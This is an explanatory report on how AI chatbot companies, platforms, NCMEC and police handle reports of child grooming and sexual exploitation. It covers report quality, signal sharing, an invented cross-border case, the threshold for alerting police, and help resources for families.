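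OpenAI wrote in its September 2025 statement on child safety that it reports every upload of CSAM and every request for it, and bans the account. The law doesn't clearly require it to report requests. For fictional sexual role-play about minors, OpenAI bans the user and reports to NCMEC "when apparent CSAM is involved". It also bans grooming, but the statement doesn't make clear whether it reports a text-only request for help with grooming. The statement doesn't include the number of reports, so it can't show how often any of this happens.

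NCMEC's own figures don't show how many reports concerned grooming. In March 2026, NCMEC gave "chat-based grooming or abuse" as an example of what its catch-all category of about 3,000 AI-related reports contains. That supports Francis's claim about AI grooming slightly better than NCMEC's later wording does.

### An invented case

Suppose a man in Portugal wants to control a 13-year-old girl in Ohio. He asks a chatbot for help, contacts her in a game, then moves the conversation to an encrypted app, where he threatens her family and orders her to hurt herself. He never asks for a sexual picture. Her mother notices an injury, finds the messages and reports them.

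| Who | What they have | What is missing or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | His requests, email address and internet address, which points to Portugal | The girl's identity, and whether he has contacted anyone |
| Game company | Both accounts and his first, friendly messages | His purpose, and everything after they leave |
| Encrypted app | Which accounts were in contact, when, and perhaps his phone number | The threats, which only the two phones hold |
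| Mother | The threats and his username | His name, his country and the earlier contact in the game |
| NCMEC | The mother's report and any earlier reports about the same username | A location for him, so it can direct the report only to police near the girl |
| Police in Ohio | The girl's account and her phone | His identity, until the app company answers a legal request |
| Police in Portugal | His home and devices, once Ohio's evidence reaches them | Records that companies have deleted in the meantime |

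The chatbot company had the first and clearest evidence of what the offender intended. Even if an employee had read his requests and closed his account, the company would probably have had no duty to report him, because he named no child and mentioned nothing sexual.

The one-year preservation period begins only when a company itself submits a report, so the mother's report doesn't trigger it. Police can ask a company to preserve an account, but only if they know the account exists. If the Portuguese police first learn about the chatbot from the offender's laptop two months later, the company may already have deleted his requests. The police could still use the messages on the girl's phone to prosecute him, so the mother was right not to delete the app.

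Reports often have to cross borders. NCMEC found that 77% of the reports it received in 2025 concerned users outside the United States, and another 14% had no known origin. It sent one report about sadistic exploitation to police in four American states and the United Kingdom, because the suspect and the victims appeared to be in different places. Police in each place then have to decide whether to take the case.

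An earlier report from the chatbot company might have helped a great deal. NCMEC would have had his email address and country before the mother wrote, and could have linked the two reports if he had used the same details in both places. But at that stage he might equally have been a man who fantasized but never contacted a child.

### Ways of joining the pieces

The Tech Coalition, an industry association, runs a programme called Lantern, through which member companies share signals about accounts that have broken their child safety rules. A signal can be an email address, a username or the hash of an image. A company that receives a signal checks its own service for a match and investigates before acting.

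In the invented case, the game company might have found the man's account from the email address he gave the chatbot company, if both companies were members of the signal-sharing program and he used the same address for both accounts. Encrypted apps can also use these signals, because they can compare account details without reading messages. Signal sharing is therefore one of the few ways companies could follow an offender from one service to the next.

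Sharing signals can also spread one company's mistake to others. If a company wrongly bans a mother who asked about grooming to protect her son, and others copy the decision, she could lose her email, games and messages at once without learning why. Each company should therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate, and give people a way to appeal.

Take It Down shares only the hashes of sexual images. NCMEC received more than 130,000 submissions to the service in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. It doesn't report how many of those files platforms found and removed. The service would not have helped the girl in Ohio, because the man had no sexual picture of her.

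Police can also send companies material they have found. Over several weeks in June and July 2026, investigators from nine European countries referred about 4,340 web addresses connected with The Com, in an operation that Europol supported. A referral is a request for review, and the company decides whether to remove the material. Europol collected the addresses in one list for deconfliction, which means checking that a removal in one country won't spoil an investigation in another.

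Europol didn't state in its announcement how much the companies removed. The number of addresses doesn't show how many offenders or victims there were, because one person can post the same video in many places. The operation may have been more useful for producing leads and showing companies what this material looks like. Removing footage of a child's injuries also takes away part of what the offender gained from it, though the group may well have other copies.

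### How good the reports are

Police can act on a report only if they can work out from it whom to look for or where to look. NCMEC found that more than 10% of company reports in 2025 contained too little information to determine where the offence took place. That is at least 2.1 million reports, about half of which came from Amazon's AI business.

At twelve companies that had each made at least 100 reports, more than half of the reports had this fault. The twelve include two chatbot makers, X.AI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In early 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvement at X.AI, Amazon's AI business and the dating app Grindr, but it didn't name Character Technologies as having improved.

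On 8 April 2026, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that together sent 81% of the year's reports. *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) gives NCMEC's findings about them. *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) summarizes an August letter from NCMEC, which is the main source for the improvements. Five of the companies are most relevant to this subject.

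| Company | Fault in 2025 | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox | Rarely reported sadistic exploitation, and failed to identify victims in reported chats | Better identification of the victim when several children are involved, and work with NCMEC on sadistic exploitation |
| Discord | Left out the location or account details of people in reported chats | Account and location details included or made available to police |
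| Snapchat | Sent too little of the conversation | More chat history, and labels for sextortion, sadistic exploitation and contact between minors |
| Meta | Sent inconsistent reports of enticement and trafficking, and failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts | More context for police, and new training on suicidal thoughts |
| X.AI | More than 90% of reports unusable at first | Past reports sent again with user and location details |

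Roblox's apparent underreporting is the most troubling fault for children in these networks. NCMEC described the platform as a primary place where suspects meet and recruit minors, yet the public reported far more sadistic exploitation there than one would expect from Roblox's own low numbers. Labels for contact between minors could also help police notice that a young suspect may be a victim.

Poor reports waste police time. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because there was too little information to open an investigation. More than 80% of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on were not actionable. The share for all Snapchat reports could be lower, because police may be more likely to give feedback on reports that frustrated them.

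After its staff reviewed the roughly 1.1 million reports it had made about AI training data, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 concerned confirmed CSAM. Nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC counted in 2025 were therefore mistakes. Amazon has retracted the false reports and now has a person confirm material from the public web before reporting it.

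Many phones can share one internet address, so police need the port number as well as the address. The port number helps a phone company tell which customer was using the address at that moment, and several companies have started to include it in their reports. Discord told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would combine reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates (the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*). Batching is sensible for old images but far too slow for a boy whose blackmailer has given him an hour, so companies should send urgent reports separately.

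NCMEC wrote in August that all eight companies had significantly improved. It receives the reports, so it is well placed to judge, but neither the summary of its letter nor the companies' replies give new rates to compare with those of 2025. The improvement also followed public pressure from a senator, and the law still lets each company decide what a report contains. If the law required companies to include the location and account details they already have, it would be harder for them to stop doing so once public attention moves elsewhere.

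### When a chatbot company should alert police

A report to NCMEC can take time to reach the right police force. If a child may be in immediate danger, a company can contact police directly. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2702, lets a provider disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. The law doesn't require disclosure, so each company sets its own threshold for contacting police.

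OpenAI's 2025 statement explains part of that threshold. When there is evidence that sexual abuse is continuing, the company's staff investigate further and send NCMEC a second report for priority handling. The statement doesn't say when OpenAI would contact the police directly, or how it would respond to a non-sexual threat to make a child self-harm.

The invented case illustrates the argument for a low threshold. The girl could not ask for help before the man contacted her, and afterwards she was too frightened. If the chatbot company had read his plan and kept quiet, her mother would reasonably ask why nobody had warned her. Companies already make such mistakes with much clearer evidence than a chatbot request, as Meta did with the 11 reports about suicidal children.

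A low threshold would also send police to many innocent people. Novelists, worried parents, abuse survivors and researchers all ask disturbing questions about grooming. A false report to NCMEC may take up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a police visit can lead to someone losing their job or their children, even if officers find nothing. Amazon's false positives show how badly a company can overestimate its own system, although they came from automated checks of web images, and a person reading a conversation should be far more accurate.

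The more widely a company shares private conversations, the fewer people who need help will confide in its chatbot. A man who is frightened by his own sexual thoughts about children might confide in a chatbot before he harms anyone, but would probably stop if he expected the company to report him to the police. A boy who is being blackmailed might also stop, for fear of being arrested himself.

Much of the disagreement is about how certain and immediate the danger must be before a company reports it. A rule that required imminent danger would cover a threat to kill someone tonight but would miss an offender who increases his demands over months, because no single message may show that serious harm is about to happen. A better test would be whether a real child is at risk of serious harm and whether police could act on the information.

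A company should alert police at once if a trained employee has read the conversation, believes that a user is threatening or planning to seriously hurt a real child, and has enough information to help find the user or the child. The user's address may be enough, even without the child's name. If a child could be in danger but the facts are unclear, a detailed report to NCMEC is usually better, because its analysts can look for other reports about the same person. A general question about grooming, with no sign of a real child, justifies closing the account and keeping the records for a limited time, but not a police visit.

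When the user is the victim, the company should involve emergency services if the child's life appears to be at immediate risk. It should not contact the parents automatically, because one of them may be the abuser.

Companies should publish these rules, along with how often they alert police and how often those alerts prove wrong. The public could then judge whether a company had struck a reasonable balance, and offenders would learn little they couldn't already guess.

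### How a child or parent can get help

The first call should be to emergency services if a child may be about to attempt suicide or is seriously injured. In the United States, a child or parent can also call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line. In Britain, children can call Childline on 0800 1111.

It is best to save the messages, usernames, payment details and dates as evidence before blocking the offender or deleting an account. It also helps to record which game or app the contact started on, since police may not otherwise know to ask that company. If the offender has threatened to send armed police to the house, warning the local police immediately lets them prepare for a false call.

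It helps to report the abuse to both NCMEC's CyberTipline and the local police. A child can make the report alone, and more than 5,700 of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 came directly from victims, over twice as many as the year before. It also helps to state plainly that someone is making the child self-harm, because a report that mentions only a nude picture may look less urgent than it is. Reporting the account to the platform as well gives the company knowledge of the abuse and may oblige it to make its own report.

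Many families fear that the child's own picture will get them into trouble. The REPORT Act protects the child in the picture, and the child's parent or guardian, from lawsuits and criminal charges for reporting it to the CyberTipline, with exceptions for misconduct. The protection doesn't cover sending the picture to a school or another parent, so nobody should forward it.

Take It Down is a free, anonymous service that helps remove sexual pictures of people who were under 18 at the time. The child needs a copy of the picture on a phone or computer, but the picture stays on that device. An edited version may have a different hash (digital fingerprint), so the family needs to submit every version they have. An anonymous submission doesn't alert police, so the family still needs to make a CyberTipline report. British children can use Report Remove.

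The similarly named TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025, requires platforms to give victims a way to request removal of real or AI-made sexual images, and to act on a valid request within 48 hours. This helps if the picture is on a platform that doesn't take part in NCMEC's service, or if the family knows where it is but has no copy.

NCMEC can also ask companies to remove abuse images, and posts that reveal personal information about a child it has identified as a victim. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average. Take It Down doesn't accept a picture of a fully clothed child's injury. The family should report that picture to the platform under its rules on self-harm, and give the page's address to the police and NCMEC, which may help them find the person who posted it.
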